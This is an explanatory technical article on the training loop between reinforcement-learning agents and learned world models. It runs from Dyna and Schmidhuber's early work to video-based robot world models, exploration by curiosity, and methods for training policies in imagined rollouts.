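# How agents and learned world models train each other

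## The loop and its parts

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model, now almost always a neural network, that predicts what an environment will do next, given what has happened so far and what an agent does. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Each can be used to train the other. The world model learns to predict from the agent's experience, which is a record of the agent's actions and what followed them. Once the predictions are good enough, the agent can practise for a while inside the world model instead of the actual environment. The improved agent then reaches situations that it never reached before, and the record of those is used to train the world model further.

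Researchers do not agree on how much the term "world model" covers. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), describes a narrow use and a broad one. In the narrow use, a world model is a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, together with a predictor of reward. In the broad use, it is any general-purpose simulator that supports reasoning about causes and about what would have happened otherwise. Training an agent requires at least the narrow kind, because an agent cannot practise in a model whose predictions do not depend on its actions.

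### A robot and a mug

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Suppose a robot arm has to move a mug from a kitchen counter to a shelf. The state of the kitchen at any moment includes the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the mug and the amount of coffee left in it. The robot seldom has access to the full state. It gets an observation, such as a camera image, and uses it to choose an action, such as a small turn of the wrist. The rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network, is its policy.

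After the action, the kitchen is in a new state and the robot receives a reward, which is a single number. Here the reward could be 1 at the step when the robot puts the mug on the shelf and 0 at every other step. If the environment doesn't provide a reward, researchers can train a reward model, which scores a state or a whole attempt.

The robot's objective is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole attempt, with later rewards counting for less. The quantity it maximises, on average, is the discounted return:

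G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first action and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a mug that reaches the shelf on step 50 earns a return of about 0.61, and one that arrives on step 100 earns about 0.37, so the robot has a reason to hurry without any separate reward for speed. A reward of 1 on every step for ever would add up to 1/(1−γ), here 100. That figure serves as a rough measure of how many future steps count, and it has the name effective horizon.

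The kitchen's transition model gives, for each state s and action a, the probability of each next state s′ and reward r, written p(s′, r | s, a). For example, if the handle is wet, closing the gripper may lift the mug nine times in ten and drop it otherwise. Nobody has this function for an actual kitchen, but engineers can approximate it with a hand-written simulator, such as a physics engine. A world model is an approximation learned from data.

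The "real environment" is whatever environment the agent must ultimately act in. In much of the research, this is a video game or a benchmark simulator that stands in for the world. A "real" step in such an experiment may take only a fraction of a second to compute, but researchers limit the number of these steps as if they were scarce.

### The four steps

In its full form the loop runs like this:

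1. Act in the real environment. The robot tries to move the mug under its current policy and logs every step: state or image, action, reward, next state.
2. Fit the world model. Each logged step is a training example, with the state and action as input and the next state and reward as the target. Nobody has to label anything, because the environment has already supplied the answer.
3. Train the policy on imagined rollouts. An imagined rollout starts from some state, often one out of the log. The policy supplies an action, the world model supplies the consequence, the policy responds to that, and so on for some number of steps. The learning algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions with a higher imagined return.
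4. Act again. The changed policy goes back to the kitchen, and its new log goes to the world model.

One pass through the loop is called a round. The world model receives real transitions from the environment, and the policy receives imagined transitions from the world model and, in many systems, real ones as well. The policy also influences the world model, because its actions determine which transitions the log contains. If a robot always reaches for a mug from the left, it produces no data on reaching from the right, so the world model's predictions about reaching from the right are guesswork.

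Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues for using world models because real actions can be slow or dangerous. A robot can move only as fast as its hardware allows. For an agent that does machine-learning engineering, a single action can be training a model, which may take days, and a scientific experiment may take months to produce a result. Other actions are quick but dangerous. An agent that practises on somebody's live computer account could move money or do something else that nobody can undo.

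Slow rewards can also leave the policy learning from outdated experience. Training systems commonly gather experience with one version of the policy and use it to update a later version. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each action by π_new(a|o)/π_old(a|o), the ratio of the probabilities that the two versions assign to action a after observation o. Yang argues that if the policy goes through many updates before the reward arrives, these ratios can grow or shrink exponentially with the number of updates. A few samples then dominate the training, or the algorithm clips the extreme ratios and learns from almost no data. A world model returns its prediction quickly, and many copies can run in parallel, so the policy can learn from fresh imagined experience.

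Yang concludes that agents should visit the real environment sparingly, and that the data from each visit should improve both the agent and the world model. The argument is about saving resources, and it holds only to the extent that what the agent practices in the world model also works there.

### Four arrangements

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from similar language for set-ups that close different amounts of the loop.

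The simplest version of the loop is a single pass with a frozen world model, which is not updated while the agent trains in it. Steps 1 to 3 happen once, and then the finished policy is tested in the real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a game-playing controller this way using data from a random policy, though they also described the repeated procedure for harder tasks.

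In the full loop, one agent alternates between gathering data in the real environment and training in the world model. Dreamer, a family of agents that learn their behaviour in imagined rollouts, works this way. The world model's errors have a chance of being corrected, because the policy that found them returns to the real environment and logs what happens.

An agent can also train in a world model learned from another agent's log, or from the pooled logs of many agents and people. Yang wants this because there may be many tasks and many policies but only one world, with one set of physical laws, so a separate model for each task throws away what the tasks have in common. The difficulty is coverage, the range of situations and actions in the data. Earlier agents determined that range, and the new agent may act in ways that none of them did. The world model also doesn't learn from the new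 agent's experience unless someone adds it to the training data.

Finally, the learned system may invent tasks as well as predict the consequences of actions. Yang writes a world model as a triple (T̂, R̂, Ĝ), in which T̂ predicts transitions, R̂ predicts rewards and Ĝ produces tasks, each with a starting situation and an instruction. For a robot, an image-editing model can insert new objects into a picture of the workspace, which is then paired with a new instruction. For an agent that operates a computer, the tasks can come from logs of people's everyday work. An invented task also needs a way to judge success, which may itself be a learned model.

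A good score after a single pass is evidence that one fixed world model was accurate enough for one task, but not that the agent would keep improving over ten rounds or that a different agent could use the same model.

### Schmidhuber's two networks and Sutton's Dyna

Neural-network researchers were using the phrase "world model" by 1985. That year, in *The Learning of World Models by Connectionist Networks*, Sutton and Pinette asked what sort of world model a network of simple neuron-like units could form from observed relationships between stimuli. By 1990, several people were connecting such models to learning agents.

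Jürgen Schmidhuber, working in Munich, coupled two recurrent networks in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*. Recurrent networks have feedback connections that give them a memory. The controller chose actions, and the model predicted the controller's next inputs, including special "pain" and "pleasure" units that carried the reward. The model learned by reducing the squared difference between predicted and actual inputs. The controller had to bring the pain and pleasure units to fixed target values. Training it by gradient descent required calculating how a small change in its weights would alter the later values of those units. Nobody can differentiate through a real environment, so the algorithm used the derivatives of the model's predictions instead.

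That algorithm takes every action in the real environment, with no imagined rollouts, and uses the model to find the direction in which to change the controller. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, Thrun (1990) instead used a model learned from interaction to refine plans. One network proposed a plan, and gradient descent through a chain of world models improved it before the agent carried it out.

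Schmidhuber described two versions of the training. In the sequential version, the model first learns from random examples of interaction, then its weights are fixed and the controller begins to learn. In the parallel version, both learn at once, which concentrates the model on the parts of the environment that the controller actually meets and lets it follow an environment that changes. But Schmidhuber noted that parallel training can fail because a wrong model gives the controller wrong gradients. The model may also lose what it learned about one region when the controller moves on to another. Training can also deadlock if the controller keeps repeating an action that looks best according to a faulty model, and so never produces the data that would reveal the fault. To counter deadlock, Schmidhuber proposed randomness in the actions, with a learned amount of variation, and extra reward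 wherever the model's predictions fail.

The experiments were small, and their results are less relevant today than the list of failures. The parallel version learned a simple memory task within a million time steps in 20 of 30 runs. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart without information about speeds, the best results came from a "perfect" model that the experimenters built from the equations of motion.

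Richard Sutton's Dyna, published in papers of 1990 and 1991, is the direct ancestor of the loop with imagined rollouts. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton put a switch between the policy and its surroundings that sends the action on each step either to the world or to the learned world model. The same learning rule applies to the result in both cases, but only a real step updates the world model.

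The version called Dyna-Q shows the rule most plainly. For every state s and action a, the agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect from taking a in s. After a transition to s′ with reward r it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a new one that takes the latest transition into account. Dyna-Q applies the formula once to the real transition, stores that transition in the world model, and then applies the formula n more times to transitions out of the world model. Nothing in the formula distinguishes the real from the imagined.

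Sutton tested the idea in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, with a reward only at the goal. With 100 imagined steps for each real one, the agent generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a draft chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, reports that in a similar maze the agent took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal behaviour with no imagined steps, five with 5 per real step, and three with 50. Plain trial and error is slower because after one trip it has learned only the last move before the goal, and each further trip adds one more. Imagined updates carry the value of the goal backwards through the stored transitions while the agent is still wandering near the start. According to *Dyna*, a section of a survey by Kaelbling and colleagues, making k imagined updates per real step takes about k times the computation of ordinary Q-learning.

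That is a large reduction in experience, but the case was easy. The maze had only 54 squares, few enough to store in a table, and the world model was incomplete at first but never wrong. Sutton therefore also changed the maze in mid-run. When a wall closed the short path, the Dyna-Q agents found another way after about 800 steps, because the old plan took them straight to the wall and the failed move corrected the model. When a shortcut opened, Dyna-Q never found it. Its world model contained no shortcut, so more practice in the model only strengthened the old route, an instance of Schmidhuber's deadlock. The one version that did find the shortcut added a bonus of ε√n to the reward for an action, where n counts the steps since the agent last tried that action for real and ε is a small constant. The bonus also led the agent to take occasional detours.

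### Large video and language models as world models

Dyna-Q's table held little besides the agent's own experience, and Yang notes that most later work also trained a separate world model for each task. A large generative model trained on a great deal of video or text can produce plausible continuations before the agent has taken a step, so fitting the world model can mean adjusting an existing network instead of training one from scratch. Images and text also give many tasks a common format, so one model can serve many of them. Yang considers this the main promise of the new systems over the original Dyna.

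The loop now extends to settings without physics, such as programming, where a language model can act as a world model for a coding agent by predicting the result of running a program without running it. In robotics, a video model can show the likely effect of a sequence of movements, and a second model that takes in both images and text can grade whether the generated video shows success or failure. Generated worlds have also become a product, as with Google DeepMind's Genie, which creates environments that a person or an agent can move around in. Yang's paper is a proposal, though, and an agent trained in generated video with a learned grader depends on two networks, either of which may be wrong.

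Internet video also seldom comes with a record of the actions that produced it. A model trained on thousands of videos of falling mugs may still have no data on what a particular gripper does to a wet handle when it receives the command "close". The model needs logs from an agent that has tried this.

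## How the agent's experience shapes the world model

To fit a world model to the robot's log, researchers adjust its weights θ until it assigns high probability to what actually happened. The usual objective is to maximise the average, over all logged transitions, of

log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

where p_θ is the world model's estimate of the transition probabilities. The logarithm makes confident mistakes expensive. An outcome to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and one to which it gave 0.001 costs 6.9.

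Many robot world models predict a sequence of future states at once. In *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) write this as p(x_{t+1:t+H} | x_t, a_{t:t+H−1}, l), the probability of the next H states given the current state, a sequence of H actions and an instruction l.

If the states are video frames, the world model is often a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. The training algorithm takes the next frame from the log, adds random noise to it, and gives the network the noisy frame together with the earlier frames and actions. The network estimates the added noise, and the loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. To generate a new frame, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. This loss takes the place of the log-likelihood and is also an average over the log.

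### The average runs over the states the agent visited

With a long enough log, the likelihood objective comes to

J(θ) = Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

Here p is the environment's true transition model, and d(s, a) is the share of logged steps on which the collecting policy was in state s and took action a. For any pair that occurs in the log, the inner sum is highest when p_θ matches p, so training moves p_θ towards p. For a pair that never occurs, d(s, a) is zero, so the prediction for that pair doesn't affect the score. More data from the same policy doesn't help, because d(s, a) stays zero. The network will still extrapolate a prediction from what it learned on other pairs, and that prediction may be accurate, but the objective doesn't train it to be.

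Training also does little to improve the world model's predictions for rare actions. Suppose the robot reaches for the mug from the left 999 times in 1,000 and from the right once. The world model gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.99 when the robot reaches from the left and 0.5 when it reaches from the right. Raising 0.99 to 0.991 improves the average log probability (using natural logs) by about 0.0010, while raising 0.5 to 1 improves it by only about 0.0007.

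*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) argues that hallucination, meaning generated video that looks plausible but departs from what the environment would do, is caused mainly by gaps in coverage. Hansen and Wang trained a world model on 427 hours of video from simulated control tasks, with every action recorded. Errors clustered in places the recorded agents had seldom visited. Some errors arose before the model predicted anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, the image encoder kept the agent and the goal in the right spots but replaced the walls with those of a maze from the training data. In other cases, the predicted future hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the actions. Long rollouts could also contain impossible events, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

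The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames, and the 20 smallest supplied 0.7%. When Hansen and Wang sampled each task equally often, rather than each frame, the model hallucinated less by their measures and its rollouts became more accurate, without new data. This is better evidence that uneven sampling causes errors than the fact that errors cluster in places agents seldom visit, since those places may also be harder to predict for other reasons.

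### Recording an agent that plays Doom

GameNGen is the clearest case of an agent generating a simulator's training data. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues built it to run the 1993 shooter Doom without the game's code (*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, 2024). As a player presses keys, a diffusion model generates the next frame, at 20 frames a second on a single chip.

The researchers first trained an agent by reinforcement learning in the actual game. They wanted varied, somewhat humanlike play rather than a high score, so the reward included a bonus for entering new areas as well as 1,000 points for killing an enemy and a penalty of 5,000 for dying. The agent trained for 50 million steps. The researchers recorded the whole run, so the data include the agent's clumsy early play as well as its competent later play. They then took Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, replaced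 its text prompt with key presses, and fine-tuned it on 70 million examples from the recordings.

To measure fidelity, the researchers compared predicted frames with actual ones by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when two images are more alike. When the model predicted a single frame from actual earlier frames, it scored 29.4, roughly the quality of a heavily compressed JPEG. Ten people watched short clips of the game and the simulation side by side, and picked out the real game 58% to 60% of the time. When the clips were taken after five to ten minutes of simulated play, the viewers did no better than chance, though the researchers could often tell the two apart within seconds.

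The amount of data affected how the game behaved as well as how it looked. A version trained on 1 million examples rendered new viewpoints well, but players could not kill monsters in it. A separate problem was that small errors build up during play, because the network's context is then its own output instead of the actual frames it always had in training. The researchers therefore added noise to the context frames during training and gave the network the noise level as an input. Without this step, image quality fell quickly after 10 to 20 frames.

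Valevski and colleagues also trained a version of the model on random key presses and compared it with the agent-trained version on recordings of people playing. Three seconds into a rollout, the agent-trained version had a PSNR of 19.0 and the random-trained version had 16.8. Near the start of a level, the scores were close, at 20.9 and 20.2, because random play covers that area too. At a medium distance, the gap widened to 20.2 against 16.5. A random policy seldom gets that far, so its log contains few examples of what is there.

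The simulation goes wrong in some locations that even the trained agent never explored. The agent's habits can also cause errors. It usually shot when an enemy was present, so repeated shooting may make an enemy appear in the simulation. The single-frame score was 25.1 on human play and 29.4 on the main test set. Differences between the agent's play and people's probably explain some of that gap, but the two test sets may also differ in difficulty.

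GameNGen was for human players, and nobody trained an agent in it, so the project covers only how an agent's play can train a world model. In DIAMOND, a diffusion world model from the same year, training alternated between the model and an agent on Atari games. Researchers have since used the idea of learning a simulator from an agent's play with physical robots.

### Human demonstrations and robot play

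Most robot world models learn from human demonstrations, in which a person steers the arm through a task. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a model is accurate on average over the states a skilled person visits, which are not the states a half-trained policy will reach. The researchers let a robot play instead. Given an image of the table, a model that takes in images and text proposed a task, such as pushing an object forward. A VLA policy, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements, then attempted it. Small changes of wording made the policy behave quite differently, and the researchers used this as an easy source of variety. The robot could play for up to eight hours without supervision.

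They fine-tuned the same video model on each kind of data and compared its predictions with recordings of more than 20 policies. The table gives LPIPS scores for four kinds of event. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look, so lower is better.

| Training data | Success | Missed grasp | Slip | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
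| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.080 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.076 |

With equal amounts of data, where the data came from clearly affected predictions of things going wrong but made almost no difference to predictions of success.

The researchers then used each world model to estimate how often 18 policies would succeed. The robot-play model's estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with success rates on the physical robot. The model trained on human play, in which a person moved the objects about freely, did worst on this test and often made blurry predictions. Yin and colleagues suggest that variety can hurt if it doesn't resemble what the policies do. The behaviour a world model's training data should cover therefore depends on the policies that will use the model. PlayWorld also fine-tuned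 a policy inside the finished model, so it went through the loop once.

### Why records of success make a world model too optimistic

Demonstration data often contain few failures, because skilled demonstrators rarely fail and researchers often discard the attempts that do. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a model can ignore the robot's action without increasing its training loss if the log contains only one action for each situation x, the demonstrator's choice π(x). For any predictor f(x, a) of whether an attempt will succeed, the predictor h(x) = f(x, π(x)) ignores the action a but gives the same output on every logged example, so its training loss is the same. If nearly all the examples are successes, a model can also score well by predicting success in every situation, whatever the robot does.

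The proof shows that an action-blind fit is possible, and experiments suggest that something close to it is common. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 configurations of world models on actions that should fail, such as gripping too weakly or releasing too early, and all 12 sometimes generated a success anyway. Fine-tuning one model, DreamDojo-2B, on successful robot data raised its completion rate on ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, but the share of failures it correctly showed as failures fell from 48.7% to 23.1%.

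Part of that fall may be an artefact, since a model that can hardly generate a success will seem good at showing failure. But weak generation can't be the whole explanation, because the larger DreamDojo-14B already had the problem before fine-tuning, when it completed only 18% of ordinary tasks and showed just 12.8% of failures correctly.

A world model can still predict failures after fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone. *Prophet*, the world model in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), was fine-tuned this way and generated realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. This is compatible with the proof because, as Xu and colleagues note, a network may carry over what it learned about actions in other situations. The examples don't show how often *Prophet* predicts a given failure correctly.

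The obvious remedy is to add failures to the training data, and the kind of failure seems to matter. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, and changed the actions from a chosen moment on. They ran the altered sequences and fine-tuned an existing world model on the results, including the sequences that still succeeded. On 484 held-out failures, a model fine-tuned on the standard data predicted success 80% of the time. Models fine-tuned on the altered sequences did so 30% to 43% of the time, across four training runs. On a physical arm, success-like predictions for failures fell from 27 in 30 to 10 in 30.

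A world model can also become less optimistic by predicting failure for everything. In one group of LIBERO tasks, the repaired model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successes. Xu and colleagues therefore measured the gap between the values that a model assigns to successful and failing actions. The gap was 0.124 when the training data included 140 altered sequences, and 0.014 when it instead included 140 failures from a policy's own fresh attempts. An altered sequence starts the same way as a successful one, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the action. The comparison somewhat favors altered sequences, though, because the test also consisted of them. Better prediction also didn't improve control, since the repaired model completed 96.6% of the LIBERO tasks and the baseline completed 96.8%.

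*WorldGuide* (2026) combines data from two sources. Deliberate disturbances in a simulator produce coarse mistakes, such as knocked-over objects. Half-trained versions of the policy often fail by a small margin, so their attempts provide data close to the boundary between success and failure. VLAW, a method that alternates between improving a robot policy and its world model, gets its corrective data from the current policy's attempts.

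### Video without recorded actions

Internet video doesn't come with a record of actions. One way to fill them in is with an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that led from one state to the next. Researchers can train it on a small log with known actions, use it to label a large amount of video, and then train the world model on the labeled video as if the labels were real.

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that the errors in such labels are concentrated at the edges of the data, where reliable supervision matters most for the world model. Some actions also can't be recovered from the images. If the gripper is already closed, a command to close it and a command to do nothing may lead to the same next image.

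SWIRL, the method in *Self-Improving World Modelling with Latent Actions*, learns from sequences of states in which the actions are unknown. It uses reinforcement learning to train two models in turn: a forward model that predicts the next state given an action, and an inverse model that infers the action between two states. The forward model earns reward for generating next states from which the fixed inverse model can recover the action, which discourages it from predicting the same future for every action. The inverse model then earns reward for inferring actions that make the observed next state probable under the fixed forward model. The method applies to language models and to models that handle both images and text.

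SWIRL brought gains of 14% to 28% on four benchmarks, which cover areas including visual change and calls to software tools. Its two models improve each other using a fixed set of observations, without an agent acting in an environment, so an error they share could persist through many rounds.

### Exploring for the world model's sake

An agent can also choose its actions to improve the world model. Schmidhuber's early controllers received extra reward where predictions failed, and in 1991 he developed this into a theory of artificial curiosity, in which the agent seeks out inputs that it cannot yet predict. However, some inputs remain unpredictable. A robot rewarded for prediction errors could watch steam rise from a cup of coffee forever, because it would never learn to predict the steam. In one of his 1991 papers, Schmidhuber instead rewarded the agent for expected improvement in the predictions.

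Plan2Explore, from Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, deals with noise by means of disagreement. Next to the world model, it trains an ensemble of K small networks, five in the experiments, that all predict features of the next image. They start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders. The reward for taking action a in state s is the variance of their predictions:

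D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) · Σ_k (μ_k(s, a) − μ̄(s, a))²

where μ_k is the prediction of network k and μ̄ is the average over all K. Where the networks have had little data, their predictions differ. As data accumulate, they converge on the same answer, and for the steam that answer is the average appearance of steam. The reward then falls to zero even though the steam remains unpredictable.

The formula stands in for expected information gain, the amount that the next observation h would reveal about the right weights w:

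I(h; w | s, a) = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(h | s, a) is the total uncertainty about the next observation, and H(h | w, s, a) is the uncertainty that would remain even with the right weights. Sekar and colleagues give every network in the ensemble the same fixed spread, so H(h | w, s, a) is constant. Maximising information gain then means seeking states where the networks' predictions lie far apart, as measured by their variance.

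In Plan2Explore, an exploration policy and a world model train each other, with curiosity in place of a task reward. The policy trains in imagined rollouts, so it can seek out states that should be informative but that it has not yet visited. The researchers supply a reward only after this exploration, and a new policy then learns the task inside the world model. On many of the 20 tasks in a physics benchmark, this new policy came close to Dreamer, which had received the task's reward throughout training.

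The policy that collects the data can limit what a world model is useful for. In one comparison, Dreamer collected data while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forwards. The resulting world model was good enough for running forwards, but for running backwards or flipping over it was about as useful as a model trained on data from random actions. Plan2Explore's model was good enough for all of these tasks.

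Hansen and Wang apply the idea to a large pretrained world model. One of their curiosity signals generates the next state several times from different random noise and measures the spread, so it needs no ensemble. All their signals rise with motion in the scene, so they divide each by the amount of motion. The agent imagines several 32-step trajectories, picks the one with the most predicted hallucination, follows it for 16 steps in the environment and plans again. Fifty real trajectories collected this way were enough to adapt the model to environments absent from its training data, with results close to those from data collected by people. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a world model's curiosity signal to guide a robot towards images that will improve its vision model.

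Signals of this kind come from the world model itself. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Action Verifier* that these signals are least reliable where data are scarce, which is where exploration most depends on them. Their method adds an independent check learned from video without recorded actions. A generator trained on the video proposes several plausible future states, and an inverse model infers an action that could lead to each one, using only the few features that actions affect. The world model then predicts the result of each action, and the agent takes the action whose predicted result is furthest from the state it was inferred from.

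Across nine simulated tasks, this doubled the world model's sample efficiency compared with existing methods. Policies refined in the improved models did about 22% better in settings with new objects and interactions. In the grid-world experiments, however, exploring meant choosing from a pool of 20,000 recorded sequences. A physical robot would first have to reach the informative state, using a policy that may never have reached it before.

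## How an agent is trained inside a world model

Once a world model has learned from the robot's log, the policy can train inside it without moving the physical arm. Training uses a very large number of imagined rollouts, and the algorithm adjusts the policy slightly after each batch.

### From a starting state to a score

The algorithm usually starts from a state recorded in the log, because the world model was trained on data showing what follows similar states. One image is often not enough. If the arm hides the mug, the world model needs earlier frames to locate the mug. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies inside video world models. On two of their three tasks, they began every rollout with 32 recorded frames.

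The policy and the world model then take turns. Many robot policies output several movements at once, so the world model generates several frames before the policy receives its next observation.

The rollout also needs a score. Some world models predict a reward at every step. For a task that ends in success or failure, a separate reward model can score the whole generated video. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model on recorded attempts, using the last moments of successful attempts as positive examples, and earlier moments of those attempts and any moment of a failed one as negative examples. *World-Gymnast* (2026) instead uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to decide whether the robot in the video has completed its task.

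Small errors in the predicted reward can add up. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model that is wrong by at most ε on each step can shift the return by up to ε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step could add up to 1, the entire reward for shelving the mug. Errors in the predicted states add a second term to the limit, and that term depends on how sensitive the dynamics, the reward and the policy are to small changes. Both terms describe the worst case. In 525 test configurations, the median gap in return was only 1.5% of the calculated limit.

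### The objective and the algorithm

Let φ stand for the policy's weights and θ, as before, for the world model's. The algorithm looks for the φ that maximises the imagined return:

J(φ) = E[r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_H + γ^H V(s_H)]

E is the average over starting states from the log, actions from the policy π_φ and next states from the world model p_θ. The hats mark predicted rewards. The sum stops after H imagined steps, and another network, the critic, outputs V(s_H), an estimate of the return after that.

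Most of the return an agent learns from can come from the critic's estimate. DreamerV3, the third version of the Dreamer agent, imagines 16 steps at a time with γ = 0.997. If every step gave the same reward, those 16 steps would supply less than 5% of the return, and the critic would supply the rest. A system that imagines the whole attempt and judges it at the end, as *WMPO* does, needs no critic.

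Dreamer agents combine the imagined rewards and the critic's estimates in a λ-return, calculated backwards from the last step:

R_t = r̂_{t+1} + γ[(1−λ)V(s_{t+1}) + λR_{t+1}], with R_H = V(s_H)

At λ = 0 the estimate relies on the critic after a single imagined step. At λ = 1 it uses every imagined reward and consults the critic only at the end. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets λ to 0.95. The whole procedure looks like this:

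```
repeat:
    s[0] = a state from the log
    for t = 0 to H-1:
        a[t] = sample from policy(s[t])
        s[t+1], r[t+1] = sample from world_model(s[t], a[t])

    R[H] = critic(s[H])
    for t = H-1 down to 0:
        R[t] = r[t+1] + γ * ((1-λ) * critic(s[t+1]) + λ * R[t+1])

    move critic(s[t]) towards R[t] for every t
    update the policy to raise the imagined return
```

No line of this touches the real environment. Researchers differ mostly over the last line, for which there are three common methods.

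### Backpropagating through the world model

A world model is a neural network, so an algorithm can calculate how a small change in one action would alter the predicted next state. By the chain rule, it can then calculate the effect on every later state and reward. Schmidhuber's controller learned from a model's derivatives in 1990, though it took all its steps in the real environment. If f is the world model's prediction, the effect of the policy's weights on the state builds up as follows:

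ds_{t+1}/dφ = (∂f/∂s)(ds_t/dφ) + (∂f/∂a)(da_t/dφ)

The first term carries forward the effects of earlier actions, and the second adds the effect of the latest one. For the mug, the result might be that turning the wrist slightly less would have brought the gripper closer to the handle. Each rollout gives a direction of improvement for every action, so this method can learn from relatively few rollouts.

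Backpropagating through a world model relies on the model's derivatives, but training on logged data checks only its predictions. A judge that outputs only 0 or 1 also provides no gradient. With large video models, the method can require too much memory and time to be practical. Amigo and colleagues found that backpropagating through their model took 45.6 gigabytes of memory and 1.5 seconds for one starting state and 16 steps. Their 128 parallel rollouts would have needed 128 high-end GPUs.

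One workaround uses two world models. A large one generates the frames, and a small one supplies only the derivatives, which the algorithm evaluates at the large model's frames. The same computation then took 59 milliseconds on a single GPU. The resulting gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the large model's own gradient, where 1 means the same direction. When the small model also generated the rollout, the similarity was 0.35. Nobody knows the true gradient for a physical robot, so these numbers measure only agreement between two learned models.

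### Treating the world model as a black box

Policy-gradient methods need no derivatives of the world model. They try actions and make the ones that turned out well more likely. The classic version, REINFORCE, estimates the gradient as the average over rollouts of

Σ_t A_t ∇ log π_φ(a_t | s_t)

where the advantage A_t = R_t − V(s_t) measures how much better the rollout went than the critic expected. The method works with any world model and any judge, including one that only answers yes or no. But if the robot drops the mug, the score doesn't show which of 40 movements was at fault. The algorithm can find out only by averaging over many rollouts, and with a video model each of them is expensive to generate.

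Averaging over rollouts also reduces the effect of some errors in the score. Timor and colleagues prove that random reward noise with an average of zero leaves the gradient estimate correct on average, and that its effect shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. When resources are limited, many rough judgements can therefore be more useful than a few accurate ones. Averaging does not remove a systematic bias. If the judge tends to accept a mug held near the shelf, more rollouts will only train the policy more reliably to hold it there.

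Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers also use to train language models, does without a critic. It runs a group of rollouts from the same starting state and compares them with each other:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose two of eight imagined attempts put the mug on the shelf. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every action in a successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and every action in a failed one gets −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the scores can't show which actions were better, so *WMPO* discards the group and samples a new one. It also clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities to limit how far one batch can move the policy.

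World models suit this method well because they can restart from the same frame as often as needed. On a physical robot, somebody would have to put every object back in exactly the same place before each attempt. *World-Gymnast* uses groups of eight rollouts, each up to 40 steps long. On three of four tasks with a physical robot, its policies did significantly better than policies trained by reinforcement learning in a hand-written simulator.

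### Imitating imagined successes

The simplest method is to generate many rollouts, keep the ones that the judge accepts, and train the policy to reproduce their actions. The objective is to maximise

Σ_{successful rollouts} Σ_t log π_φ(a_t | s_t)

This is supervised learning on the policy's own best imagined attempts instead of human demonstrations. In effect, it is a policy gradient that weights every success by 1 and every failure by 0. VLAW, for example, improves its robot policy this way.

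Training is stable and needs no critic. The method also suits robot policies that generate movements by diffusion, because it doesn't require the probability of an action, which is hard to calculate for these policies. But the policy learns nothing from failures, and if it never succeeds in the world model, it has nothing to imitate. The method also gives clumsy successes the same weight as efficient ones.

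### Compressed states and pixels

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains almost 200,000 numbers, most of which have little to do with the mug. A latent world model encodes the image as a much shorter code, then predicts the next code from the current one and the action. The policy learns from the codes, so the model doesn't have to draw the imagined frames. This saves enough computation to make long training runs practical, but the policy can't respond to anything the encoder has left out.

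Other world models generate frames. Hou and colleagues note that frames preserve more detail about space and contact, but that the model must then keep a long video coherent and physically plausible. Zhu and colleagues chose frames because a VLA policy has learned to interpret ordinary images and can't apply that learning to an unfamiliar code. Their world model also makes its predictions in a compressed space, but it decodes every frame before the policy receives it.

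Generating video by diffusion is slow because each frame may take many denoising passes. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes one remedy, Horizon Imagination, which denoises several future observations in parallel.

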